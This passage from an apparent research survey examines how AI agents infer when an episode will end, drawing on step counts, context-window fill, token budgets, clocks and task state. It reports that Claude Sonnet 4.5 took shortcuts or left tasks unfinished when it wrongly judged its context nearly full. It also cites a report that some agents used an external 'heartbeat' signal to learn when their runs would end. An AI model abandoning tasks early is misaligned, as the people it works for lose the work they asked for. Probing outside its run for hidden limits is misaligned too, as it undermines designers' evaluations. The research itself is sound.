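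Under a constant hazard, the step count carries no information about the remaining length, but people can still act as if it does. Duffy and colleagues discovered this by accident in an experiment designed to test whether people cooperate when cooperation pays. Because participants played against the Grim program, the researchers could follow each player's choices beyond the first round without guessing what the player thought of the opponent.

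In the main experiment, 100 students and 149 online workers each played 24 games. The screen always showed the continuation probability, which took six values from 0.1 to 0.7, with four games at each value. Subjects had to pass a quiz on the rules before starting. The right policy was to defect throughout the 16 games with a value of 0.4 or less and to cooperate throughout the other eight. Only two students and one online worker did so without a mistake.

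Many players instead cooperated for a while and then defected for the rest of the game, a pattern that Duffy and colleagues call end-timing. End-timing can't be optimal under a constant hazard, because a player who was right to cooperate in round 1 is also right to cooperate in round 5. Yet it became more common with practice. Between the first and second halves of the session, it rose from 10 to 14 percent of games among students and from 8 to 12 percent among online workers.

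A follow-up experiment with 101 other students used continuation probabilities of up to 0.85, which made games longer and the students' guesses about the last round easier to see. At 0.85, a game lasts 6.7 rounds on average. One student played three such games. In the first, the student correctly guessed that round 6 was the last, defected then, and earned 45 points more than constant cooperation would have. The second game lasted 15 rounds, but the student first defected in round 6, was punished for the remaining nine rounds, and lost 360 points as a result. In the third, which lasted 10 rounds, the student first defected in round 7 and lost 90 points by doing so.

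The choices fit a version of the gambler's fallacy, in which a player believes a game is "due" to end because it has already gone on for some time. They would also fit a belief that the experimenter will certainly stop the game at some round. A player who believes this, and thinks the game is likely to continue until then, should cooperate before that round and defect in it, as the Selten objection would lead one to expect. Duffy and colleagues infer beliefs from choices, so they can't distinguish between these two explanations. Players may also carry over expectations from the lengths of earlier games.

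Some of the apparent end-timing is probably confusion. About three quarters of subjects across the samples switched from cooperation to defection at least once, but more than half also made the opposite switch, which is always a mistake against Grim. Confusion probably doesn't explain all of it, though. After adjustment for earlier defections and other factors, the probability of cooperation was 28 percentage points lower in round 4 than in round 1 among students with above-median scores on a test of reflective thinking, and 10 points lower among the other students.

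Experience did not always correct the error. In the main experiment, 17 of the 100 students earned at least as many points as the optimal policy would have, without following it. Duffy and colleagues attribute such results to lucky guesses about the end. In the longer games, where lengths varied more, nobody beat the optimal policy. These players show an endgame effect without horizon leakage, because the count they responded to contained no information about the end.

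### When a fixed end supports more cooperation

Uncertainty about when the game would end reduced cooperation in an experiment by Bigoni and colleagues, although the end of a game is usually hidden to protect cooperation. The 240 subjects, mostly students in Bologna, played a prisoner's dilemma in nearly continuous time and could switch between cooperation and defection every 0.16 seconds. Mutual cooperation earned each player 1 point per second and mutual defection earned nothing. If only one player defected, that player earned 2 points per second and the other lost 2.

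Each subject played 23 games, each with a new partner. Some groups played games of exactly 20 or 60 seconds, with the remaining time visible on a graph. Other groups played games that had a constant chance of ending at each 0.16-second tick, either 0.8 percent (an average of 20 seconds) or 0.27 percent (an average of 60 seconds).

| Average duration | Fixed end | Random end |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 65.5% of time spent cooperating | 66.9% |
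| 20 seconds | 63.3% | 52.3% |

The difference is statistically significant in the short games but not in the long ones. In the short games, the medians, at 79 and 47 percent, are further apart than the means. Friedman and Oprea's *A Continuous Dilemma* (2012) had already reported high cooperation with a known end, with median rates of mutual cooperation of about 90 percent in most of its 60-second games.

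Players responded to the known end. In the 60-second games, cooperation broke down an average of 17.7 seconds before the end in the first six games, but only 7.1 seconds before it in the last five. In the 20-second games, the interval shrank from 7.4 to 3.8 seconds. Selten and Stoecker saw the opposite in games with ten separate rounds, where cooperation broke down earlier as players gained experience.

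The players' quick reactions help explain why. A player who defects first gains only until the partner reacts, which took about one and a half seconds. The gain is about 1.5 points, while a full minute of mutual cooperation earns 60, so knowing exactly when the game ends gives a player little advantage. Continuous time also has no last round from which backward induction could begin.

Bigoni and colleagues attribute the lower cooperation in short games with a random end to learning. Almost 8 percent of the random 20-second games end within 1.6 seconds, before a betrayed partner has had time to react, and in those games defection is the better choice. They calculate from measured reaction times that constant defection against a partner who starts by cooperating earns an average of 0.48 points per second under the random 20-second rule, compared with 0.14 under the fixed one. Mutual cooperation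 earns 1 point per second under both rules, but players who judge strategies by their past results get a noisier signal of its advantage when the end is random, so they take longer to adopt it.

Another 48 subjects played games with the same varied durations as the random 20-second games, but were told each duration at the start. They cooperated 57.1 percent of the time, compared with 52.3 percent in the random games and 63.3 percent in the fixed ones. They began 77.9 percent of games by cooperating, compared with 65.9 percent when the duration was unknown. Because the announced and random games had the same durations, the announcement accounts for the difference between them. Players often defected from the start when they knew a game would be very short, and cooperated more readily when they knew it would be long.

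## How agents keep track of elapsed steps

The calculations for different stopping rules assumed an agent that counts its steps without error. An agent without a clock has to get that count from something that changes at every step, either inside the agent or in what it observes. Its architecture determines what it can use. A recurrent network can update an internal state, while a network without memory has only the current observation. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, can look back over the text so far.

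### Counters inside recurrent networks

A recurrent network passes part of its internal state from one step to the next, so it can carry a running count. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) examined whether training produces such a count. Their agent looked at a simulated screen and acted by moving its gaze slightly at each frame. In each trial, a red flash started an interval of 10 to 100 frames and a yellow flash ended it. To earn a reward, the agent then had to wait equally long, within a tolerance, before moving its gaze onto a target.

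The recurrent agent used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a common recurrent network with memory cells whose values it updates at every step. It reproduced the intervals almost perfectly, including some that were not in its training, so it had learned a general rule and not just a list of durations. Deverett and colleagues summarized the activity of its 128 memory cells by the pattern that accounted for most of the variation. In effect, the network counted up and then down, with this activity rising steadily between the two flashes and then falling back to its initial value by the time the agent had waited for the right interval.

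In another version, the researchers kept the LSTM's random initial weights fixed and trained only the rest of the agent, which learned the task equally well. The time signal therefore does not have to come from training, although the agent must still learn to use it.

Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, studied an LSTM agent that watched a video one frame at a time. In the main example, it earned a point for marking every fourth frame and lost a point for a wrong or missed mark. Activity in its memory oscillated with a period of four steps, and the units with the most influence on the marking action peaked at every fourth frame. The agent could use this rhythm to tell where it was in a four-frame cycle, but not how many cycles had passed. To predict the end of its 20-step episodes, it would also have to count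 cycles.

Once trained, the agent scored the maximum of 5 points on a blank video and 4.35 on a video of random frames, so it no longer depended on visual changes to keep time. But agents trained only on blank, constant or random frames failed to learn the task in the same amount of training. Pednekar and colleagues infer that the agent first extracts timing information from coherent images and later internalizes it. If so, removing time cues only after training may not stop an agent from keeping time.

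Kabir, Mochizuki-Freeman and Tiganj (2025) report in *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory* that LSTM agents learn timing well only over a limited range of durations. They built a memory, modeled on theories of animal timing, whose uncertainty grows in proportion to the elapsed time, and agents with this memory learned over a much wider range. Such a memory is useful for judging roughly when the end is near, but much less useful in the Last Moment problem, where an error of one step cancels the whole gain.

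### Agents without memory

Deverett and colleagues also trained a feedforward agent, which has no memory and chooses each action from the current frame. After the red flash, it moved its gaze along nearly the same path in every trial. When the yellow flash came, it switched to a second path that led to the target, and this path was longer after longer intervals. The position of its gaze therefore indicated how much time had passed. The agent learned more slowly than the recurrent one, its waits varied more, and it generalized less well to new intervals. It also made the longest waits too short and the shortest too long.

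An agent without memory can therefore still keep time if it can alter what it observes, but the lack of memory limits how long it can do so. If nothing else in the environment changes, a memoryless agent that always responds to the same observation in the same way will repeat itself as soon as an observation recurs, so it can't measure more steps than there are distinguishable observations along its path. An agent that can rest its gaze on many points of a screen can keep time for longer than one that can only walk around a tiny room.

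This limit may explain why a memoryless agent did so much worse in the cooking tasks introduced in *Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez et al., 2026). The agent moves around a grid of at most 15 cells, puts an onion in an oven, waits for the soup and delivers it. It can see its own position and whether the oven is on, but not how long the oven has been running. In one task, the oven runs for a short or long time, such as 4 or 12 steps, and the agent must take the soup to the counter that matches the duration.

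The memoryless agent learned to deliver soup in every training run, but it learned to choose the right counter in only 8.3 percent of them. An LSTM agent with 125 memory units succeeded in all of its runs. Pednekar and colleagues conclude that the learning method isn't enough for reliable timing in this task without memory. The small grid may be part of the reason, since a walking agent soon runs out of new positions, but they didn't test larger grids.

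These experiments rewarded agents for accurate timing. A designer who wants to hide the horizon would not normally do that, so it matters whether agents learn to keep time without such a reward. In another Chronocooked task, which is closer to this situation, the soup is always ready after a fixed number of steps, between 4 and 24 depending on the version. The agent earns the same reward whenever it delivers the soup, apart from the usual discount for delay. Trying the oven too early carries no penalty, so an agent can do perfectly well by trying it at every step, without estimating the time.

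The memoryless agent did roughly that. LSTM agents with 125 or 256 memory units usually waited until close to the right moment before starting to try the oven continuously, and waited longer when the cooking time was longer. They had learned the duration even though nothing rewarded them for estimating it accurately.

### Position in a transformer

A transformer processes each token using attention, which takes weighted averages of information from other tokens. Attention by itself ignores token order, so designers usually add position encodings. A relative encoding adjusts the attention between two tokens according to their distance. An absolute encoding is a vector for each position that the model adds to the token's input, so the model receives a token count as part of its input.

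Transformers can learn to track position without positional encodings. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model without them, and it predicted text almost as well as a standard model. They then trained a small network to predict each token's position (0 to 1,023) from the model's activations. The first layer contained no information about position, but by the middle layers the predictions were about as accurate as for a model with learned absolute encodings.

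Haviv and colleagues suspect that the information comes from causal attention, which allows each token to attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If a model can estimate how many tokens a given token can attend to, it can also estimate that token's position. In support of this, they found that a model trained to fill in missing words, in which every token can attend to the entire text, failed to learn the task without positional encodings.

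A model could track its position by averaging over every token it can attend to. Suppose that the first token carries a marker with the value 1 and all other tokens have the value 0. At position n, the average is 1/n, which is 0.1 at the tenth token and 0.001 at the thousandth. Real models may use something else, and *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) proposes a mechanism based on the similarity of nearby tokens' representations. Position information can be present even without training. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) found it in a randomly initialized transformer with random inputs, much as Deverett and colleagues found a usable time signal in an untrained LSTM.

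The averaging example also shows why such a count becomes less exact as it grows. The values for the tenth and eleventh tokens differ by 0.009, but those for tokens 1,000 and 1,001 differ by only 0.000001. The position estimates of Haviv and colleagues were also more accurate near the beginning of a text than later.

### From tokens to steps

An agent's steps vary in length, so a text of 20,000 tokens could contain ten steps or two hundred. To find the number of steps, a language model has to count its earlier turns, which appear in the text as alternating blocks of its own output and tool results, unless the harness numbers them. The model can also keep its own tally by writing "step 12" in one turn and "step 13" in the next, so that it only has to read one number and add one. Like the feedforward agent with its gaze, the model leaves the count where it will observe it at the next step.

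Without a tally, the model has to count internally, and research on a smaller counting problem suggests that it will do so only approximately. To predict the next line break in fixed-width text, a model has to track the number of characters since the last one. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, does this. The model adds up token lengths to keep a running character count, and it uses the count to estimate the distance to the end of the line. An agent would need the same kind of calculation to work out its remaining steps from its elapsed steps and a known limit.

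Gurnee and colleagues found character sequences that disrupt the count. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that line breaks became much less accurate when the researchers removed the three main directions in the model's activations that represent the count. Even after the model was trained specifically on this task, its line breaks were off by 4.6 characters on average. Counting turns in a long agent run is a different problem, so its errors may be larger or smaller.

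Some harnesses remove the text that the model would use to count steps. Compaction does this by replacing earlier text with a summary, which also lowers the token count. If the summary omits the step count, the agent has to recover it from elsewhere, such as a file of notes.

A sliding window, in which the harness drops the oldest text as new text arrives, limits how many steps an agent can count. If every episode lasts 100 steps and the agent can see only the last 20, it can count exactly through step 19. From step 20 onward it always sees 20 steps, so without other cues it could be at any of the 81 steps from 20 to 100, which is 6.3 bits of uncertainty. A single step number in the visible text would remove that uncertainty.

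### Real time

If a harness stops an episode after a set number of minutes, the agent needs to estimate wall-clock time, which neither steps nor tokens measure directly. *ChronoState* (2026) points out that a token's position is not a measure of elapsed time. For example, a tool call that takes an hour can leave exactly the same text behind as one that takes a second.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, describe the relationship as

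elapsed time = number of tokens × seconds per token

A model generates tokens at a fairly stable rate, so if it knew that rate, it could estimate how long its output took. The time per token varies widely for text it receives, because a user may type a short question slowly or paste a long document in an instant. The model does no computation while it waits for input, so it has nothing to count to measure the wait.

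Wang and colleagues tested whether models connect length with time by showing six models pairs of written answers and asking which had taken longer to generate. Accuracy ranged from 67 to 92 percent without extra cues and from 93 to 100 percent when the prompt included token counts. The researchers also told the models in these conditions that the same model had produced both answers at a constant speed, so the task amounted to comparing lengths and didn't require a model to detect the passage of time during its own work.

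*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) reports that models are poor at estimating how long their own work takes. Across 68 tasks and four model families, estimates made beforehand were four to seven times too long, often because the models predicted minutes for tasks that took seconds. Estimates made afterward were wrong by about a factor of ten in either direction.

Newer agents can estimate a task's duration much better after finishing it, provided that their records contain time cues. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how long they had taken on 23 tasks they had just finished. With its session intact, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps, other time cues and the model's reasoning from the record, the factor rose to 5.38. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, it rose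 to about 2.6. Many agents had searched their own transcripts for clock readings, which suggests that their accuracy came largely from reading the time rather than sensing it.

The remaining text still contained some information about time. Most of the error for Sol and Astra came from short science questions, and without those, their typical error factors were 1.7 and 1.4. In a preliminary study, the number of visible events in a transcript correlated more strongly with running time in Anthropic's Claude Code harness (0.91) than in OpenAI's Codex (0.52). An agent that can count its steps can therefore roughly estimate the time, but the accuracy depends on the harness.

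Access to a clock doesn't help an agent that doesn't check it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a set time. Both Astra and Fable could check the time, but Astra finished within 5 percent of the requested duration in 63 percent of its runs, compared with 4 percent for Fable. In one run, Fable was asked to work for 75 seconds but thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock, and answered after fifteen minutes.

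An agent can also look for a clock outside its own run. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation from September 2026. It reported that agents believed to come from internal OpenAI runs had used an external "heartbeat" signal to find out when their runs would end.

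## Context windows and token budgets as cues

The amount of text in an agent's context window usually grows with every step, even if the agent has no clock or step counter. Because the window has a fixed size, the amount of text in it can also be a cue to how much of the episode is left.

### Why a full window predicts an end

The harness resends the whole history at every step, and that history shares the context window with the instructions, the tool definitions and the model's new output. According to *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, the window holds one million tokens in most of the company's newer models and 200,000 in the others. If the input alone is longer than the window, the API returns an error. If a recent model reaches the limit while writing, its output stops there. The episode can't continue unless the harness shortens the history.

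If the window holds W tokens, the history already takes up C of them, and an average step adds a tokens, the number of steps that still fit is about

(W − C) / a

An agent that has used 160,000 tokens of a 200,000-token context window, and uses an average of 2,000 per step, has about 20 steps left. The estimate is uncertain because steps differ in length. If step lengths vary independently with a standard deviation of 2,000 tokens, the number of remaining steps has a standard deviation of about 4.5. When 160,000 tokens are still free, the estimate is 80 steps, give or take 9, and when 8,000 are free, it is 4, give or take 2. The estimate therefore becomes more precise as the window fills, but it rarely identifies the last step, which the Last Moment problem would require. It is more useful for decisions such as whether to start another large subtask.

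An agent can fit more steps under a token limit by writing shorter answers and opening fewer files, but it can't postpone a step limit. Cognition observed something like this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ran many tool calls in parallel early in its window and became more cautious as it approached the limit.

The amount of text in the context window doesn't always reflect how much work the agent has done. With some older Claude models, the API removes the model's earlier reasoning from the history, so a step with a lot of reasoning may add very little text. A harness can also delete old tool results, which leaves less text in the window later in the episode than there was before.

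### Budgets an agent is told and limits it infers

To use the formula, an agent needs the size of the window and the amount already used. The harness or the API can write these numbers into the text, and then the agent only has to convert tokens into steps. Otherwise the agent has to infer them. It can estimate the amount used from its own sense of position in the text, and it may have learned during training the usual window size of models like itself. But an agent that assumes a window of 200,000 tokens when it has one of a million will expect to run out after using a fifth of the available space.

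A token budget that the designer deliberately shows the agent is a disclosure. It is a leak if the designer meant to hide the limit and another part of the system reveals it. This could happen with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic's API automatically gives both models their token figures, even if the designer leaves every limit out of the prompt. The system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, includes the context window's total of 200,000 tokens. After each tool call, the API adds a line with the tokens used so far, the total and the remainder, for example 35,000 used and 165,000 remaining.

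The October 2025 version of Anthropic's documentation, *Understanding the context window*, described these models as "natively trained" to use the figures to persist with a task until the end. It compared a model without the figures to a cooking show contestant without a clock. At that time, the displayed total could also be 500,000 or one million tokens, depending on the service.

Anthropic's newer models don't receive these automatic figures, but developers can set a task budget for many of them. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes this budget as a soft target for all the work that follows one user request. The model receives a running countdown that covers its reasoning, tool calls, tool results and answers.

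| Claude models | What the model is told about remaining tokens |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Total window at the start, and usage after every tool call, automatically |
| Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5; Sonnet 5.5; Haiku 5.5; Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | A countdown, if the developer sets a task budget |
| Opus 4.5 and 4.6; Sonnet 4.6 and 5 | Neither |

The countdown doesn't measure how full the context window is. In an example from Anthropic, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens makes three requests while checking a program for security problems. They use 5,000, 6,800 and 7,200 tokens, which leaves 81,000. The harness resends the growing history with each request, but the countdown includes each message only once. The budget is separate from the hard limit on each response, and the model may exceed the budget to finish an action that would be disruptive to interrupt. An agent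 can therefore use its task budget to infer when it is supposed to finish, but not necessarily when the harness will stop it.

### A display that announces the end

Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, used a more forceful display in a research harness at Meta. Their Direct Control Agent is a language model that delegates work to other model calls ("workers") and decides when to submit an answer. The agent and its workers share a budget, which in the main experiments was 100 calls for reasoning problems and 1,200 for reconstructing a computer program.

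The system prompt gives the total number of calls and says that updates will follow. After each tenth of the budget, the harness adds a message with the calls used, the total and the remainder. At nine tenths it adds another message, which begins "FINISH NOW" and tells the agent to submit its best answer on that turn. If the agent ignores this instruction and runs out of calls, the system submits the most recent worker's output, which may not be the best one.

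How much the agent learns from the updates depends on the task. In the reasoning problems, each worker uses exactly one call, so the agent could keep count itself. In the programming task, a worker may use many calls, and the agent may not know how many until the next update, which arrives only every 120 calls. The final message matters more than the updates because it lets an obedient agent know for certain which decision is its last, even if it has not kept count.

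Dahal and colleagues propose an alternative agent that divides each decision into four stages and gives the budget only to the stage that weighs the options. The stage that generates the options doesn't receive it, so that valuable ideas can still be considered even if they would use a lot of the budget. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, this agent passed 71.5 percent of the programming tests on average, against 63.7 percent for Direct Control. The two agents also differ in how they handle memory and make decisions, so the result doesn't show how much hiding the budget from one stage contributed.

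### Context anxiety

The best-known case of an agent responding to its context window comes from September 2025, when Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cognition called it the first model it had seen that was aware of its own context window. As the window filled, the model summarized its progress and settled on fixes more quickly. It also took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was near the limit, even with plenty of room left. Its estimates of the remaining tokens were precise but consistently too low. Cognition called this behavior "context anxiety", though the term doesn't require the model to feel anything.

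The model also wrote notes to itself in files, more often near the end of its window. It wrote longer summaries when the window was shorter, and sometimes used more tokens on them than on the problem. Cognition considered replacing its own memory system with these notes, but the notes left out important details and performance fell.

Cognition first tried to correct the early stopping with instructions. A reminder at the start of the prompt wasn't enough, so it added another at the end. It then found that enabling the one-million-token window, then in beta, while capping use at 200,000 tokens worked well. The model behaved normally, apparently because it treated the full window as available. After 180,000 tokens, a 200,000-token window has 20,000 left, while a million-token window has 820,000.

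Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices*, from October 2025, warned that Claude might try to wrap up work as it approached the context limit. If a harness compacts the history, the guide recommended telling the model that it does. The sample prompt states that compaction will allow the work to continue indefinitely, and instructs the model to save its progress before the window refreshes and not to stop early because of the token budget.

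Anthropic's engineers also changed the harness. Anthropic reports that, in its work on long-running coding agents, Sonnet 4.5 showed context anxiety so strongly that compaction alone did not give good results on long tasks. Under compaction, the same agent continues from a summary, and the anxiety can persist. The engineers instead used context resets, which clear the window and start a fresh agent with a structured handoff containing the state of the work and the next steps. Resets avoided the problem, but they made the harness slower and more complicated, used more tokens, and required the handoff to contain everything the next agent needed.

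When Anthropic moved to Claude Opus 4.5, its engineers dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. They wrote that the new model had "largely removed" the behavior. Anthropic's later *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the behavior was gone and the resets had become "dead weight".

### What the reports support

Sonnet 4.5 probably changed its behavior when it expected to run out of context, since Cognition and the model's developer both observed early stopping and altered their harnesses because of it. Long text could also have caused the shortcuts, because models often become less accurate as their input grows. However, Cognition's remedy raised the apparent limit while keeping the maximum amount of text at 200,000 tokens. If the early stopping disappeared at the same text lengths, the model's belief about its limit explains it better than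 the length of the text does.

The evidence is weak by experimental standards. Neither company published controls, the number of runs, or completion rates with and without the remedy. Cognition's 12 percent improvement applies to the rebuilt Devin as a whole, which had a new model and many other changes. Enabling the larger window may also have changed something besides the model's belief about the window's size. A proper test would give the same model the same tasks, vary the window size shown to the model independently of the real cap, and compare how often the model stops early after equal amounts of text.

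The wrong estimates are also hard to interpret. If Devin's requests included the API's automatic figures, the correct remainder was in the text and the model somehow failed to use it. Cognition doesn't report whether the requests included those figures, or how it obtained the model's estimates. Either way, the case is poor evidence that an agent can recover a hidden limit, because the API was designed to tell Sonnet 4.5 the size of its window, and the model's estimates of the remainder were wrong. The case does illustrate how a model's belief about its limit can affect its behavior.

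The improvement in Opus 4.5 also has more than one possible cause. Anthropic changed the whole model, and according to the current documentation, Opus 4.5 doesn't receive the automatic token figures. If it didn't receive them during the engineers' tests either, their absence could explain some of the improvement. Training on episodes that stopped at the window limit could have produced the original behavior, but neither company has identified a cause in these accounts.

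There is no comparable report of context anxiety in later Claude models, though the documentation mentions related problems. As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists "early stopping in long agent prompts" among the differences between Haiku 5.5 and Haiku 4.5, and "finishing long tasks" among those between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5. These entries aren't evidence that the context window was responsible, because the list doesn't give a cause and an agent can also stop early because it wrongly thinks it has finished or because it is waiting for the user's approval.

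Newer models respond to budgets they are told about. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Task budgets* warns that a model given far too small a budget, such as 20,000 tokens for a coding task of several hours, may refuse to start, cut the task down drastically or stop with a partial result. It recommends raising the budget before looking for other causes of this behavior, which can be sensible if the budget is real but is a fault if the stated number is wrong.

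### Estimating how many tokens a task still needs

To judge whether a task will fit in its remaining budget, an agent has to know how many tokens are left and estimate how many the task still needs. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the second part, estimating the tokens still needed: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Instant and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B.

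The test has four kinds of task. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets on an eight-by-eight grid, with a cap of 2,500 tokens. In Search-R1, it answers questions that require several searches, with a cap of 3,500 tokens. In SWE-bench, it fixes real software problems, with a cap of 160 turns. In Warehouse, it manages inventory for 24 simulated weeks, and the budgets are money, time and storage space instead of tokens.

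Lin and colleagues let an agent complete a run without a budget limit and recorded its usage. They then replayed the run up to each turn, added a summary of usage so far, and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could answer with a range or declare the task impossible. Because they asked after the run, the resources used to make estimates didn't count toward the task's usage.

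The hit rate is the share of estimates, on runs that eventually succeeded, in which the true remaining cost fell within the model's range:

| Model | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.3% | 23.1% | 46.4% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 36.5% | 45.1% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 20.7% | 8.8% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 44.3% | 21.4% | 36.0% | 24.7% |
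| Qwen3-235B | 6.5% | 0.0% | 10.8% | 17.3% |

A model could raise its hit rate by giving very wide ranges, so a separate score also rewards narrow ones. If a task needs another 1,000 tokens, ranges of 800 to 1,200 and 500 to 1,500 both contain the right answer, but the first scores 0.6 and the second scores 0. Success at the task only weakly predicted accuracy at estimating. On Search-R1, Opus succeeded more often than Sonnet, but Sonnet's ranges contained the right answer more often.

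All five models tested in BAGEN, in all four environments, underestimated how many tokens they still needed more often than they overestimated it. This error leads an agent to keep going when it can't finish. In runs that eventually failed, the models still judged success possible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget, and their judgment changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Cognition reported a different error in Sonnet 4.5, which underestimated how many tokens it had left. That error leads an agent to stop too early.

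The judgments were useful despite these errors. Stopping a run as soon as the model declared the task impossible would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Lin and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict whether a Sokoban run would succeed and to estimate a range for its resource use. Its accuracy in predicting success rose from 25.5 percent to about 90 percent. Its ranges contained the true value only 10.5 percent of the time before training and 47 percent afterward. Training on very wide ranges raised that figure above 90 percent, but the midpoint was then typically off by 170 percent of the true value. Models trained on one task kept only 17 to 36 percent of their score on another, so the skill seems to depend heavily on familiarity with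 the task.

BAGEN tests estimation, not horizon leakage. The model receives its past usage, and the cap is part of the setup, so the scoring doesn't require the model to discover a hidden limit. The agent estimates its own finish, F, rather than the imposed limit, L. These estimates still matter for leakage, because even an agent that knew L exactly would often be unsure whether it would finish before reaching it.

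### Why compaction makes a full window a false sign

If a harness compacts the history, the agent continues working from a summary after the window fills. Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens, and whenever the history reaches 180,000, the harness replaces it with a 20,000-token summary. The first compaction comes after 180,000 tokens of work, and each later one after another 160,000. An episode with a million tokens of work goes through six compactions and ends with the window only one-fifth full. An agent that took a nearly full window as a sign that the episode was ending would be wrong six times and would have no warning of the real end.

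In such a harness, a filling context window mainly predicts the next compaction. This can still be useful to the agent, because a summary may omit details it will need. Saving notes as the window fills, as Sonnet 4.5 did, is a reasonable way to prepare for compaction and need not be an endgame effect. Abandoning the task at that point is a mistake if the agent could have continued.

A token budget can remain informative after compaction. When Anthropic's server compacts the history mid-task, the countdown continues from where it was. If the developer's own program does the compaction, the server has no record of the tokens already used, so the program has to supply the number remaining. For example, when an agent has used 45,000 tokens of a 128,000-token budget, the program should send 83,000. If it sends no figure, the countdown restarts at 128,000. If it sends 83,000 but also resends the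 messages that used the 45,000 tokens, the server counts those tokens twice and shows the model only 38,000. Anthropic warns that this can cause the model to wrap up too soon.

The full record of an episode can also survive outside the window. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system in which a permanent log stores every event of a session, and the harness can retrieve earlier parts of the log by position. An agent with access to those positions could use them to recover the step count that a summary left out. But the log would not contain the episode's limit unless something in the session had revealed it.

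## Task progress and changes in the environment as cues

An agent that has lost count of its steps and tokens can still find cues in the state of its environment. A nearly solved puzzle, an overdrawn bank account or a date in late December can suggest that the episode will end soon. A designer can usually delete a step counter without affecting the task, but many of these cues are part of the task.

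### What the state of the world reveals

Progress toward a goal is a cue when reaching the goal ends the episode. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the episode ends when every box is on a target. An agent that sees the last box one square from its target can tell that a single push will end the episode, even if it remembers none of its earlier moves. Hiding the boxes would remove the cue, but the agent could no longer plan its moves.

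When running out of a resource ends the episode, the amount left is a cue to how much of the episode remains. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) has language models run up to four online stores for a simulated year, starting with ¥100,000. A run ends early, in bankruptcy, on the tenth consecutive morning with a negative bank balance. Of 90 runs, 17 were overdrawn on at least one morning, and 10 of those went bankrupt. Seeing an overdrawn morning therefore raises the probability of an early end from 11 to 59 percent, across all models. No tool reports how many mornings in a row the account has been overdrawn, but an agent that checked its balance daily could keep count. Hiding the balance would change the task, because managing cash is part of what the benchmark measures.

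A weak agent can predict the end of an episode better from the state of its business than from the date. *RetailBench* (2026) simulates a shop for 180 days and reports only each model's longest run. Even so, only two models reached the last day. One other model lasted 130 days, and the rest lasted 58 to 73.

The current date is a cue when the episode ends at a fixed point in a simulated calendar. Fan and colleagues simulate stores in the calendar year 2026 and tell the agent the current time every morning. The agent's goal is to have as much money as possible at the end of the year, which discloses the end date. Without that disclosure, the date 20 December would still be a strong hint that the episode was about to end, if the agent expected the simulation to cover one calendar year. Removing all dates would change the task, because demand depends on weekdays, seasons and promotions.

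A scheduled event can also help an agent infer how much of an episode remains. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coffee supply chain for 90 days and announces the dates of a festival that raises demand. The festival doesn't end the run, but if it always began ten days before the end, an agent with experience of earlier runs could use it to predict when the run would end.

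An agent that knows how many days are left may not know how many steps are left, because it can take any number of steps in a day. In E-Commerce Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 432 turns for the year, and Gemini 3.5 Flash needed 2,628. At the same pace, with a fifth of the year left, Claude would have about 86 turns to go and Gemini about 526. The agent can also reach the end date in fewer steps by skipping to the next day, as it could in the earlier *Vending-Bench* (2025). Converting days to steps is easier in *StoreBench* (2026), where nearly every tool call uses up one operation and each result shows how many operations are left before the clock advances.

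The last steps may also look different from the others. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adds a turn after the final action, in which the model learns the outcome and reassesses its progress at every earlier step. This turn reveals the end with certainty, but the agent can no longer act on the environment. A request for a final report before the last action would reveal the end while the agent could still exploit it, much like the "FINISH NOW" message in Meta's harness. The designer can usually remove this cue without changing the task by asking for the report after the last action, unless the report is what the task is meant to produce.

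### When the agent's own action ends the episode

In some environments, the agent can end the episode at any step. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had two copies of a model play a game in which each chose in every period to attack or do nothing. A player's best outcome was attacking a peaceful opponent, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Any attack ended the game after that period. The prompt gave the current period number but described the total number of periods as unknown. If neither player attacked, the program stopped the game after period 10.

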